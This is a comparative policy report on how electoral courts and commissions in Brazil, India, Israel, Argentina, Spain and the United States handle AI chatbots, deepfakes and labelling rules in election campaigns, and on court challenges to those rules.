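A company that fears a penalty may program its chatbot to refuse any question about candidates. The audits offer some evidence that voters get less information as a result. When Meta AI avoided ranking candidates in March, it also cited no official sources, news or polls. DeepSeek ranked candidates half as often in May as in March, and the share of its answers that cited news or polls fell from 100% to 42%.

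But DeepSeek also referred users to official sources more often, in 50% of its answers compared with 23% in March. A refusal that directs a voter to the candidates' registered programmes is better than one that offers nothing further. The rule forbids favouring candidates but allows describing them, so a chatbot could still compare what each candidate proposes on health.

Whether companies take that risk depends on the court. If judges adopted ITS Rio's broad reading, even a careful comparison could be a breach because it has to put one candidate first, and refusing to answer would be the safest policy. The court could prevent this by stating that factual summaries, poll results with a named source and complete lists are lawful.

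### A court that regulates technology

The order on compliance plans reads much like an agency regulation, with thresholds, required indicators and provisions for audits. The court's president issued it alone and decides whether a company may withhold information. If the president rejects a company's refusal to provide information, the court publicly records the company as partly non-compliant. The same court may later judge a case against that company.

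This role developed gradually. IDP's study examines the court's agreements with platforms for the 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections, and its title refers to paths towards "co-regulation", in which companies and a public authority share the work. The 2026 plans keep part of that idea, since companies choose their own technical methods and the court supervises the results, but filing a plan is now mandatory.

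The 1997 elections law gives the court a fair legal argument for supervising campaign advertising. The chatbot rule stretches that power further, because a company that answers a voter's private question is not running a campaign, and the advertising rules exempt private messages between people. This would probably be a company's best argument against paragraph 1-C.

The practical argument for the court writing the rule is that nobody else had done so in time for the election. However, supervising AI companies could divert staff and expertise from the court's cases. An independent agency could inspect the systems and leave the court to judge disputes, but Congress would have to give the agency that job.

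### No watermark at the source

The labelling rules do not require developers of image and voice tools to mark the output. A built-in mark would help most where the labelling rule is weakest, which is when a supporter chooses not to disclose the use of AI. The mark would already be in the file, and platforms could detect it automatically.

Some developers add marks without a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's plan discusses provenance signals for images, which record where a file came from and how someone has edited it. Such a duty would extend the practice to less careful companies. It would do little to stop a determined forger, who can remove the hidden data by taking a screenshot or run a downloadable model that adds no mark. The duty still seems worthwhile for widely used tools, because many people who make political fakes are supporters using ordinary apps.

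The TSE has signed an agreement with an AI company to prevent the cloning of candidates' voices, Terra reports. Such agreements could stop some fakes before they are made, but a forger can still use a company that hasn't signed one.

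## India's enforcement through instructions to parties

The Election Commission of India (ECI) regulates AI in campaigns through instructions to parties, and it has issued three on synthetic content since May 2024. India has no electoral rule on AI that carries its own penalty, so when a party ignores the instructions, the commission has to turn to the platforms or the police. The party's opponents often go to court.

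### What the instructions rest on

Article 324 of the Constitution empowers the Election Commission of India to supervise, direct and control elections, according to the commission's *Handbook on Media Matters for CEOs & DEOs* (2024). Indian courts have read the article as a reserve power that lets the commission act on matters legislation does not cover. No election statute mentions deepfakes, so the commission could write to the parties about them without waiting for Parliament to legislate.

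That power is considerable during a campaign, as two measures unrelated to AI show. The Election Commission of India's *Commission’s second Suo motu report on two month’s enforcement of MCC* (2024), which covers the first two months of that year's general election campaign, lists the removal of Andhra Pradesh's police chief. The commission also barred the president of the BRS, a party in Telangana, from campaigning for 48 hours over remarks at a press meet.

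The parties have accepted the Model Code of Conduct, the main text that applies to them, but it is not a statute and breaking it is not in itself a crime. It takes effect when the Election Commission of India announces an election, as it did in the state of Bihar (*ECI issues directions for strict implementation of Model Code of Conduct*, 2025). Under the code, parties should confine criticism of their rivals to policies, past record and work, and avoid unverified allegations. Before the Bihar vote, the commission confirmed in *ECI directs political parties to adhere to MCC and relevant guidelines* (2025) that these rules also apply to social media posts.

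A party that posts an AI video before the announcement therefore doesn't break the code, even if everyone knows an election is coming.

Statutes also cover some of the conduct addressed in these instructions. In 2024, the Election Commission of India reminded parties of the Representation of the People Acts of 1950 and 1951, as well as the technology and criminal laws. Under the 1951 act, appeals to religion and false statements about a candidate's character are corrupt practices. A winner can lose the seat for them, but only through a court case after the result.

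### Three instructions in eighteen months

The commission issued its first instruction on 6 May 2024, after the Delhi High Court had directed it to consider a complaint about the risks of deepfakes. Two of the general election's seven phases of voting were already over. Parties had to meet the three-hour deadline for taking down a deepfake and "identify and warn the responsible person within the party", as LatestLY reported. They also had to report unlawful content and fake accounts to the platforms. If a problem persisted, they could appeal to a government committee that reviews platforms' decisions.

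*Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer of Delhi, reproduces the wording of the ban. Parties must not let their accounts publish deepfakes "which violate the provisions of extant rules and regulations". On that wording, the instruction forbade only what some other law already forbade, and only the deadline was new.

In January 2025 the commission also urged parties to label campaign material that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". The reporter Shemin Joy noted that this came days after Delhi's police opened a case against the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), which then governed the city, over AI videos of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Home Minister Amit Shah.

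The most detailed instruction followed on 24 October 2025, about two weeks before Bihar voted. The commission warned of synthetic content's "ability to masquerade as the truth", Deccan Herald reported. Business Today (2025) lists what it required of parties and candidates:

- a label covering at least 10% of the visible display, at the top of the screen in a video, or the first 10% of an audio recording;
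- the name of whoever generated the content, in the caption or metadata;
- no synthetic content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that misleads voters;
- removal of such content from official party channels within three hours of notice;
- internal records of all AI-generated material.

The records must include the creator's details and the time of creation so that the commission can check them, according to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025). The instruction stays in force until the commission withdraws it.

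India's 10% requirement is easy to check, whereas Brazil leaves judges to decide what counts as prominent. On a phone video 1,920 pixels high, a full-width label would have to be 192 pixels tall, which is hard to miss. The audio rule works less well because, taken literally, it would require a minute of disclosure for a ten-minute speech, compared with three seconds for a 30-second advertisement.

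The consent rule is much less strict than Brazil's deepfake ban. In 2024 the DMK, Tamil Nadu's governing party, circulated an AI video in which its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praised his son's government. Under the October 2025 instruction the party could probably do this again with a large enough label, because nobody would be misled into thinking Karunanidhi was alive. But the instruction doesn't specify who can consent on behalf of the dead, which matters when a rival party wants to use a dead leader's voice.

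### New duties for platforms

For a long time, the commission had less power over the platforms than its orders implied. In April 2024 a citizen, Ashlesh Biradar, used India's freedom of information law to ask what legal power it had to order the removal of posts. The commission pointed to a voluntary code of ethics that the internet industry had adopted for the 2019 election, according to Samariya (2025) in *Ashlesh Biradar vs Election Commission Of India*.

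That helps to explain how X responded to the commission's orders in the same month. X hid four posts by politicians from four parties, including the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), for the rest of the election period, but it also published the orders and announced that it disagreed with them, as Maktoob Media's *X takes down posts by leaders of BJP, AAP, YSR Congress, TDP* (2024) reported.

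In February 2026 the national government strengthened the legal basis for removal by amending the Information Technology Rules of 2021. The amendments took effect on 20 February, just over three weeks before the commission announced elections in four states and the territory of Puducherry. They cover synthetic audio and images that appear authentic, but exclude routine edits and accessibility features. Platforms must label the covered material. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

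The amendments cut the time for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). The three hours run from a court order or a notice from an authorised official. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that in August the government presented the shorter deadline as part of its campaign against deepfakes.

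An earlier draft of the amendments had also required labels to cover 10% of the display. The government dropped the figure and asked only for a prominent, noticeable label. The rules that legally bind companies are therefore vaguer than the commission's instruction, which gives an exact figure but has no set penalty. Copying that figure into the national rules would have let platforms measure labels automatically.

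### The prime minister's mother

On 10 September 2025 the Bihar branch of Congress, the main national opposition party, posted a 36-second AI video in which Prime Minister Modi's late mother, Heeraben, appears in his dream and criticises his politics. The caption said that mother had come in the "sahab's" (master's) dream, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Patna High Court directs congress party to remove AI video*.

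The lawyer Vivekanand Singh and others challenged the video in the Patna High Court. The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025) reported that they called it defamatory and argued that it broke the Representation of the People Act's limits on parties. Congress denied any disrespect. Its spokesman Pawan Khera described the scene as a mother trying to educate her son, according to Deccan Herald's *Patna High Court directs Congress to take off AI-generated video*.

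On 17 September, a week after the post, Acting Chief Justice P. B. Bajanthri and Justice Alok Kumar Sinha told the parties to the case, and anyone else sharing the clip, to stop circulating it until further orders. They set the next hearing for 15 October. Bihar Congress deleted the video, and the court sent notices to the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi, the election commission, Meta, Google, X and the technology ministry, according to Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi’s Mother* (2025).

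The judges based their reasoning on dignity rather than deception. SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* summarises their provisional view that a constitutional democracy cannot tolerate "humiliating a sizeable class of persons". They also cited the rights to reputation and equality, and the limits the Constitution allows on free expression.

This reasoning is weak for an order against political speech. The video showed a mother and her son, so it is hard to see which class of people it humiliated. The judges did not ask whether voters might mistake the scene for a real recording, and their reasoning would apply equally to a hand-drawn cartoon with the same script. In the order that stopped the video, they also told the petitioner to supply it on a USB drive, which suggests that the court did not yet have a copy.

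The election commission took part in the case only as a respondent. The Model Code took effect in Bihar 26 days after Congress posted the video, so the commission could not have relied on the code in September. Even the October instruction might have allowed the video. Heeraben Modi could not consent, but the instruction prohibits unauthorised likenesses only if they mislead voters, and few people would mistake a depiction of a dream for real footage. With a label of the right size, the video would probably have complied with the commission's rules but still broken the court's order.

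### "Assam without BJP"

Five days after the Congress video, the BJP's Assam branch posted its own 36-second AI video on X, titled "Assam without BJP". According to Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video*, it showed Muslims in public places across the state and appeared to suggest that they would overrun Assam if the party lost power.

Congress asked the election commission to act, but The Wire reported at the time that the commission had not responded. The Wire also noted that the 1951 act classes appeals to religion as a corrupt practice. The state branch of Congress filed a complaint on 18 September. According to The Wire, Anjana Prakash, a former judge of the Patna High Court, and the journalist Qurban Ali asked the Supreme Court to have the post removed. The Wire found that the party behind the post had kept posting attacks on Muslims for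 weeks.

Rediff's *SC notice to BJP's Assam unit over 'Muslim takeover' video on X* (2025) reported that two Supreme Court justices issued notices to X and the Assam BJP on 7 October. A notice is a request for the other side to respond, not an order to remove content. It is unclear whether the court later ordered the video removed.

The two videos were similar in length, technique and timing, and each came from a state branch of a national party. A court stopped the video about the prime minister's mother within a week. Three weeks after the BJP posted the Assam video about Muslims, the applicants had obtained only a request for a reply, although that video could do more harm because it targeted a religious minority in a tense state.

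The comparison shows how much the election commission's method depends on election timing. The code was not in force for either post, and the commission announced the Assam election exactly six months after the video appeared. For that reason, and because different courts handled the cases, the comparison doesn't prove that the commission favours the BJP. Labelling the video "AI-Generated" would not have helped much, because its message about Muslims would have been the same.

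### What the authorities enforced

India has published figures for each recent round of elections, but only the Bihar police separated out AI:

| Election | Published figure | AI content |
|---|---|---|
| General election, to 14 May 2024 | About 425 major complaints from parties and candidates, 400 of them closed | No figure |
| Bihar, to 29 October 2025 | 21 police cases; 184 links and posts removed | 6 cases and 17 video links |
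| Five assemblies, 15 March to 19 April 2026 | More than 11,000 posts and links acted on | No figure |

The Election Commission of India's 2024 report gives two examples that come close to enforcing rules on generative AI. The commission ordered a police case against an Instagram account called Bol Himachal over "morphed" images of Congress leaders, which could have been made without AI. It also had a post by the BJP's Karnataka branch taken down, and the police opened a case.

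The Karnataka post was an animated video with caricatures of Rahul Gandhi and the state's chief minister placing eggs in a nest. There is no evidence that AI made it, but it helps show how quickly the commission's orders took effect. The party posted the video on 4 May, and it disappeared from X on 8 May after an order from the commission, according to JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024). Karnataka had finished voting on 7 May.

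The commission sometimes deals with the party directly. On 17 November 2024, it told its chief officer in the state of Jharkhand to have the local BJP take down a video that appeared to break the code, and to demand an explanation. Bar and Bench's *Jharkhand BJP takes down controversial video ad after ECI rap* reported that the party complied.

The Bihar figures come from the state police's Economic Offences Unit, which monitored social media in three shifts a day. It opened cases against the BJP, Congress and the RJD, a large regional party, over posts that it said spread religious and caste hatred. The six deepfake cases were part of the same total, according to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025), but it is unclear whether they named any party. Police asked platforms to remove all 17 of the AI videos and recommended that the national government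 block two. AI accounted for more than a quarter of the cases in the count, which ends a week before voting began.

The 2026 total is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026) describes the posts as breaches of the code, threats to public order and false stories about the voting process. State officials with powers under the Information Technology Act handled roughly 300 a day. But "acted upon" covers removals, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals, so a rumour that an official corrected but left online would still count. The total doesn't show how many posts were removed or how many were made with AI.

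The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, a Dutch-based group, studied the Assam campaign and counted at least 432 AI-generated posts between November 2025 and early April 2026, BOOM reported. One falsely showed Gaurav Gogoi, the leader of Congress in Assam, reciting Pakistan's national anthem on India's Republic Day. The foundation identified 31 deepfakes of Gogoi and 119 breaches of the Model Code. It found that the commission had not acted on any of the breaches and that the platforms had not removed or labelled any of the content, according to Scroll.

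The foundation campaigns on human rights and used its own method to decide what was AI-made, so its numbers are estimates. The Quint reported that it analysed 8,635 posts, so 432 is 5% of the total. The code was in force for less than one of the five months the study covers. Still, a fake of an opposition leader reciting a hostile country's anthem is the kind of content the commission had told parties to remove within three hours. Fact-checkers separately found at least 19 unlabelled AI election videos from early 2026 in four states, several of them on official party accounts.

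### An instruction without a set penalty

The most common criticism is that a party loses nothing by ignoring the commission. After the first instruction, the Indian Express, in an article summarised by Firstpost, described a mere warning to the person responsible as "lacking teeth". The newspaper also asked what it means for a deepfake to "come to the notice" of a party that posted it from its own account. If the time limit for removal starts only when someone complains, a party can leave a deepfake up until then. The instruction also didn't mention WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India.

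The later instructions are detailed but still leave gaps in enforcement. The October 2025 text specifies the size of the label but sets no consequence for leaving it out. The Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi also tells staff that posts on a party's own accounts don't count as political advertisements, so they don't need the official approval that paid advertisements need before publication.

The Election Commission of India promised in a note before the Bihar vote to deal strictly with any violation. It can censure politicians, stop them campaigning for a day or two and ask the police to open a case. A 1968 order on party symbols also allows it to suspend a party's official recognition for defying the Model Code of Conduct or the commission's lawful directions.

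The criticism is right about the AI instructions but too broad when applied to the commission as a whole. The commission has punished politicians for remarks at a press meet, but there seems to be no reported case of it barring one from campaigning over a deepfake. A rule barring a party's leading campaigners from campaigning for 48 hours after a second unlabelled fake would need no new statute, and parties would notice it more than a fine.

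The police are a poor substitute for enforcement by the Election Commission. An Indian criminal case begins with a first information report (FIR), which only records an accusation and opens an investigation. An FIR can frighten an ordinary user even if the case never reaches a verdict, while a national party can treat it as just another complaint.

### Complaints of uneven treatment

Critics also accuse the commission of being lenient with the government. The London Story's *Tech Harms and Human Rights in India's 2024 Elections* says that civil society groups and researchers overwhelmingly saw the commission as biased or inactive in that year's election. It cites an open letter from 87 former civil servants complaining of the commission's "strange diffidence". These opinions are informed, but they don't measure how the commission treated comparable complaints.

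The commission responded to such criticism by saying that it had closed 94% of about 425 major complaints, of which about 170 came from Congress, 95 from the BJP and 160 from others. It was also sending notices to the presidents of both main parties, so that leaders would answer for their campaigners. In July 2026 the chief commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, told media officers that the commission bases every action on the Constitution and electoral law, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026).

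The commission's figures don't establish whether it was even-handed, because it counted a complaint as closed whether it upheld or dismissed it, and gave no success rate by party. After four of the seven phases of voting, the complaints still open were those that Congress and the BJP had made about divisive speeches by each other's leading campaigners, on which even-handedness matters most.

The individual cases are mixed evidence on whether enforcement favoured the BJP. The BJP was among the parties whose posts X hid in April 2024, and among those that the Bihar police booked. But the case against AAP in January 2025 began with a BJP complaint, and AAP dismissed the accusations as political, as BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* reported. Delhi's police answer to the national home ministry, so they were investigating an opposition party for mocking the minister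 who oversees them.

In March 2026 Kerala police booked X and one of its users over an AI video that allegedly showed Modi and the election commission in a misleading and defamatory way. The police said it could "undermine the credibility of constitutional bodies". According to Scroll's *Kerala Police books X, one account for sharing ‘defamatory’ AI-video about Modi*, the commission was among those that had alerted the police to the video, and the police were working under the commission at the time because the code was in force. The commission was thus a target of the video, a source of the complaint and the body supervising the investigators. Even if the video was unlawful, an independent judge should have decided that first.

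### Fewer details than in 2019

The commission used to publish more detail about removals. After the 2019 general election, it reported that platforms had removed 909 posts on its orders and listed them by company and type of breach, according to Scroll. The breakdown showed that the commission was mostly enforcing a rule about timing. Facebook accounted for 650 of the posts, and 482 of those were political messages in the 48 hours before the end of voting, when Indian law restricts campaigning. Another 43 of the 909 were voter misinformation.

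In 2026 the Election Commission gave one rounded total for a far larger operation. The commission has described its reports as a commitment to transparency, and it issued 63 press notes in the first two months of the 2024 campaign. But it sends its orders only to the platforms, and when Biradar asked whether people got a hearing before their posts came down and whether they could appeal, it answered that no such information was available. In July 2025 India's chief information commissioner found this reply sufficient.

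According to the one figure Biradar obtained, the commission sent Facebook 21 removal orders between January 2023 and 19 April 2024, the day the general election began. Only two of them were for that election. One order can cover many posts, so the number of orders is not directly comparable with the 650 removals of 2019.

The commission could fill most of these gaps from records it should already have. State officials know which posts they reported and when, and parties have had to log their AI material since October 2025. Seven more states are due to vote in 2027. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies expect AI videos of leading politicians. A table of removals by party, platform and type of content would let voters check the commission's claim that it treats everyone alike.

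## Authorities without an AI rule, and courts that blocked one

India's election commission had instructions on AI but no set penalty for ignoring them. Authorities in Israel, Argentina and Spain have had to decide whether older laws were broad enough to cover deepfakes that no election rule on AI covered. California passed laws against election deepfakes, but a federal judge ruled that one violated freedom of speech and that another conflicted with the legal protection of platforms.

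### Israel: unfair interference under a 1959 law

In July 2026, Justice Sohlberg ordered Bezalel Smotrich to remove a video he had posted on Facebook. The video showed Gadi Eisenkot and Mahmoud Abbas shaking hands before Mansour Abbas, an Arab member of the Knesset, joined them. Smotrich's caption disclosed the use of AI.

Eisenkot's party, Yashar, and the association Bocharim BeYisrael challenged it in two petitions. Israel's new disclosure rules didn't apply, because they took effect on 26 July, the day of the ruling, and cover only material first published from then on, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI ELECTION RULES*. Sohlberg instead applied section 13 of the 1959 law on campaign methods, which forbids unfair interference with a party's election campaign, as Ettinger (2026) reported for the news site ynet.

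Sohlberg reasoned that Smotrich's video showed a scene that looked real but had never taken place, and that it suggested a political link between Eisenkot and Mansour Abbas that did not exist. The video could therefore mislead voters, and Sohlberg concluded that misleading them in this way was unfair interference. This last step stretches the law the most, because "interference" more naturally describes tearing down posters or disrupting a rally, and the video did not stop Yashar from campaigning.

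Sohlberg found the caption insufficient because users would not always notice it, given its wording and the way Facebook displays posts. Smotrich and the Religious Zionism party had to delete the video at once from every account they controlled. Smotrich replied that the truth would remain after the video came down because "reality is not AI", according to Israel National News.

The news site Walla (2026) reported the next day that the party had removed the video but immediately reposted it with a tag stating that AI had created the images. This response was predictable, because if the problem was that viewers might miss the caption, a clearer notice arguably solved it, even though the invented meeting stayed in the video. It is unclear whether anyone challenged the second version.

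The disclosure rules are more precise than the ruling. They apply only to AI material that viewers could mistake for an authentic record of a person, place, event, document or object. In a video, the notice must stay visible as long as the altered content does. An audio recording needs a spoken notice at the beginning and the end, while Brazil requires one only at the beginning.

### Three later disputes in Israel

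Within days, Likud released an AI video in which Eisenkot turned away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt and embraced Mansour Abbas. Critics thought the figure resembled Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in December 2023. Likud denied that the resemblance was intentional and replaced the figure with a woman. The Jerusalem Post called the video "cruel and reckless" in a 31 July editorial, *Israel must enforce its new election rules*.

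A label would have done little about that cruelty, because the scene was offensive even to people who knew it was fake. The editorial also warned that campaigns may find it worthwhile to break the rules if the worst consequence is having to label or delete a post that has already gone viral. Smotrich's repost supports this concern, since the party lost only the first version of the video.

On 6 August Sohlberg ruled against Eisenkot in Likud's case over a video with digitally generated soldiers. Israeli law restricts the use of the army in campaign advertising, but that restriction had not yet taken effect when Eisenkot published the video. Sohlberg relied instead on a permanent ban on using public assets in campaigns. According to Ettinger's first report on the decision, the uniforms and soldiers were a significant part of the message and created a link between Eisenkot and the army. Ettinger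 and Azoulay (2026) call this a "forbidden link".

This also stretches an older law. An AI-generated soldier takes nobody away from military duty and uses no army equipment, so the asset must be something like the army's public standing. On that view, the use of AI made little difference, since a video with actors in rented uniforms would probably have broken the same ban. The newspaper Globes (2026) reported in September that Sohlberg faced a similar question about campaign advertisements with AI-generated children and set a limit for the politician Benny Gantz.

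In the next major dispute, on 1 October, Sohlberg rejected two petitions against a video from Smotrich's Religious Zionism party. The video showed Supreme Court president Isaac Amit and Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara as protesters holding signs against Smotrich, with police dragging them through burning streets. Sohlberg reasoned that campaigns may use a senior public servant's image to express political criticism (Baruch, 2026, *Judge clears Smotrich's explosive campaign video targeting judges*).

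Sohlberg, the deputy president of Amit's court, admitted that the video was hard to watch. But Ettinger reported that the decision found no legal ground for removing it and left the matter to the voters. An elections chair who protected a colleague from ridicule would have been hard to trust in later cases.

The July and October rulings are compatible. A handshake between two politicians was plausible, and a voter who believed it had happened would have been misled about Eisenkot. Few people would believe that police had dragged the country's most senior judge through a fire. However, press accounts of the October ruling mention the right to criticise officials, not the lack of realism, so a campaign would be taking a risk if it treated the two rulings as a complete test.

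The October case also shows how slow a ruling can be. Eisenkot complained that the party had released the video in the ten days before Yom Kippur, which fell on 21 September. Sohlberg's October decision therefore came at least ten days after the release. The delay did no harm because the video was lawful, but ten days is a long time for an unlawful video to stay online.

### Argentina: deception on the eve of a vote

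On 17 May 2025, the day before Buenos Aires elected members of its city legislature, a fake video appeared in which Mauricio Macri announced the withdrawal of Silvia Lospennato, his party's candidate. The video promoted the rival list of La Libertad Avanza, President Javier Milei's party. The city's electoral tribunal ordered the social network X to take the video down.

Argentina has no AI rule, so it applies an older offence. Article 140 of the National Electoral Code makes it a crime to use deception to induce someone to vote a particular way or to abstain, punishable by two months to two years in prison. According to Lawand, the National Electoral Chamber, the country's highest specialised electoral court, later described the video as an electoral crime.

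Lawand describes the use of article 140 against deepfakes as reasoning by analogy. That would seriously weaken a prosecution, because criminal courts shouldn't punish conduct merely for resembling an offence. But applying the article to the Macri video hardly requires an analogy, since the video contained a lie and told viewers which party to vote for as a result. A fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe would be a harder case, because a prosecutor would have to argue that it implicitly told viewers how to vote.

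It is unclear how quickly X complied, or whether a court has punished anyone over the video. Lospennato came third with about 16% of the vote, some 14 points behind the winner, La Libertad Avanza. The video may have lost her votes, but its effect would have had to be extraordinary to explain a gap that large.

Lawand, who works at Brazil's regional electoral court in São Paulo, contrasts Brazil's preventive model, which sets rules in advance, with Argentina's reactive one, in which judges step in afterwards. The Macri case supports only part of that contrast. The tribunal could order the removal without a definition of a deepfake, because Macri could say that the announcement was false. A Brazilian-style rule would have helped mainly by making X liable before any order arrived, which matters on the night before a vote.

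Argentina and Brazil are both parties to the American Convention on Human Rights. Article 13 of the convention allows states to hold people responsible for what they have said, but only under rules that the law expressly sets out. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also requires a restriction to be necessary for an aim that the convention allows. Argentina can reasonably argue that the law set out the rule applied in the Macri case, because its legislature passed article 140. Brazil's deepfake ban covers far more material, but it is easier to challenge on this point because an electoral court wrote it.

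### Spain: invented confessions with a faint label

Spain's main opposition party, the conservative People's Party (PP), released its deepfake advertisement in the third week of October 2026. The official campaign for the 29 November general election did not begin until 13 November, according to Qué!'s *Deepfakes en la campaña electoral del 29-N* (2026). The same source also mentions invented postmen and fake opinion polls among the AI content of the pre-campaign period.

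Barrionuevo (2026) reported in *El PP defiende su vídeo 'deepfake' contra el PSOE* that the PP's video recreated the faces and voices of six people linked to the governing Socialist party (PSOE). They appeared to admit to taking kickbacks, paying for sex and other misconduct. A fake Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, spoke of getting a university post through her husband's job. A fake José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former prime minister, spoke of hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines referred to ongoing investigations in which Gómez and Zapatero had denied wrongdoing.

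Tiny, almost transparent letters at the bottom of the video disclosed the use of AI. It had nearly 2 million views by 23 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

Borja Sémper of the PP argued that nobody was meant to think the people on screen were real, and that the video used digital tools to expose the Socialists' hypocrisy. Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, replied that people who weren't used to AI could easily be misled. Most of the nine legal experts the newspaper El País consulted sided with the PP on the law, because the video carried a label and had a satirical tone.

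The satire argument is reasonable for the video as a whole, since six people are unlikely to confess one after another in an opponent's advertisement. It is weaker for a short excerpt, because someone who saw only the Zapatero scene on a phone might miss both the joke and the label, and would already know about the investigation. The PP would have had a harder case to defend in Brazil, where satire gets less protection if a clip looks real.

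El Plural's *El PP lleva los 'deepfakes' a la campaña y abre una batalla* (2026) reported that the PSOE was considering a complaint by 24 October. The complaint went to the Central Electoral Board, which supervises Spanish elections. The board rejected it on or shortly before 19 November, ten days before the vote and about four weeks after the video appeared.

Press accounts disagree on how the board rejected the complaint. El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026) reports that the board dismissed it, which would normally mean that the board had considered the arguments and found no breach. El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE* (2026) reports that the board declined to admit it, in which case the board may not have decided whether the video was lawful. The decision would then give much less reassurance to the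 next party that publishes such an advertisement.

Leire Díez, a former PSOE member whose likeness appears in the video, separately asked a court on 23 October to make the PP take it down, reportedly accusing the party of defamation and digital identity theft. A civil court in Madrid summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing, according to Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026). Such a hearing gives the two sides a chance to settle and doesn't decide who is right. The article's headline also describes the electoral board as endorsing the video's distribution, which is an overstatement if the board only refused to hear the complaint.

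It is unclear whether any court or authority has ruled on the video since the election. A later ruling would come too late to help the PSOE's campaign, but it could still help Díez, because a person's reputation and control over their own likeness matter after polling day.

Spain may have had a better legal basis outside election law. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, a duty scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. The duty is lighter for obviously satirical work, but the notice must still be clear and distinguishable, which is hard to reconcile with almost transparent letters. Electoral boards do not ordinarily enforce the act, so a party with a good complaint about a label might have to take it to a different authority in the middle of a campaign.

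### The American commission that declined to write a rule

In 2023 Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaign advertisements. The FEC enforces the campaign finance laws for presidential and congressional elections. It refused in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation stating that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used.

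That ban forbids candidates and their agents to pose as another candidate or party in a way that damages them. It also forbids anyone to raise money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate. Using an AI-cloned voice to pose as a caller from a rival's campaign would fit the ban well. An advertisement like the PP's would not, because the party published it under its own name and so didn't mislead anyone about who was speaking. A fake by an anonymous supporter would usually fall outside the first part of the ban.

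Other federal law can sometimes apply where there is no AI rule. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. The FCC therefore didn't have to prove that the message had changed anyone's vote. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the criminal charges in June 2025.

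The caller ID law worked because Kramer used the telephone. It would not cover the same recording on Instagram.

### California's laws and freedom of speech

State legislatures did more than the federal authorities. California passed two laws in September 2024 that a court later rejected, while Minnesota has had a criminal law since 2023:

| | California, AB 2839 | California, AB 2655 | Minnesota |
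|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | People who distribute election content | Large online platforms | People who distribute deepfakes |
| Main duty | Not to spread materially deceptive content knowingly or recklessly; to label parody | To remove or label deceptive content | Not to spread a realistic deepfake without consent in order to hurt a candidate or influence a vote |
| Enforcement | Civil lawsuits | Civil lawsuits | Criminal prosecution |
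| Result in court | Unconstitutional, August 2025 | Blocked by federal law, August 2025 | First challenge failed on procedural grounds |

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, brought the leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*. In the summer of 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which Kamala Harris, then running for president, called herself "the ultimate diversity hire" in a cloned voice. Elon Musk shared it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that such a video should be illegal and signed the laws two months later.

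The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehood alone as a reason to remove protection. Fraud and defamation remain punishable, but they also involve harm, such as lost money or a damaged reputation.

A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Judge John Mendez, who heard the Californian case, accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections but objected to how much speech AB 2839 restricted. The law covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and it let recipients of such content sue over it. In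 October 2024 Mendez described the law as "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and temporarily blocked most of it.

California argued that AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a label. But the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and Mendez found that on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

Mendez also saw less restrictive remedies, such as a public reply from the candidate or a defamation suit if the fake does serious damage. Neither would have worked in time against the fake about Lospennato. A law limited to fake withdrawals and false voting instructions in the last few days before a vote would be easier to defend, because the state could show a specific harm that a reply can't repair in time.

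Brazil's deepfake ban would almost certainly fail this test, since it requires neither a false statement nor proof of harm. South Korea's 90-day ban would be just as vulnerable.

### Platform immunity

AB 2655 instead failed because it conflicted with Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law. Section 230 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplies, and it overrides state laws that impose liability inconsistent with that protection.

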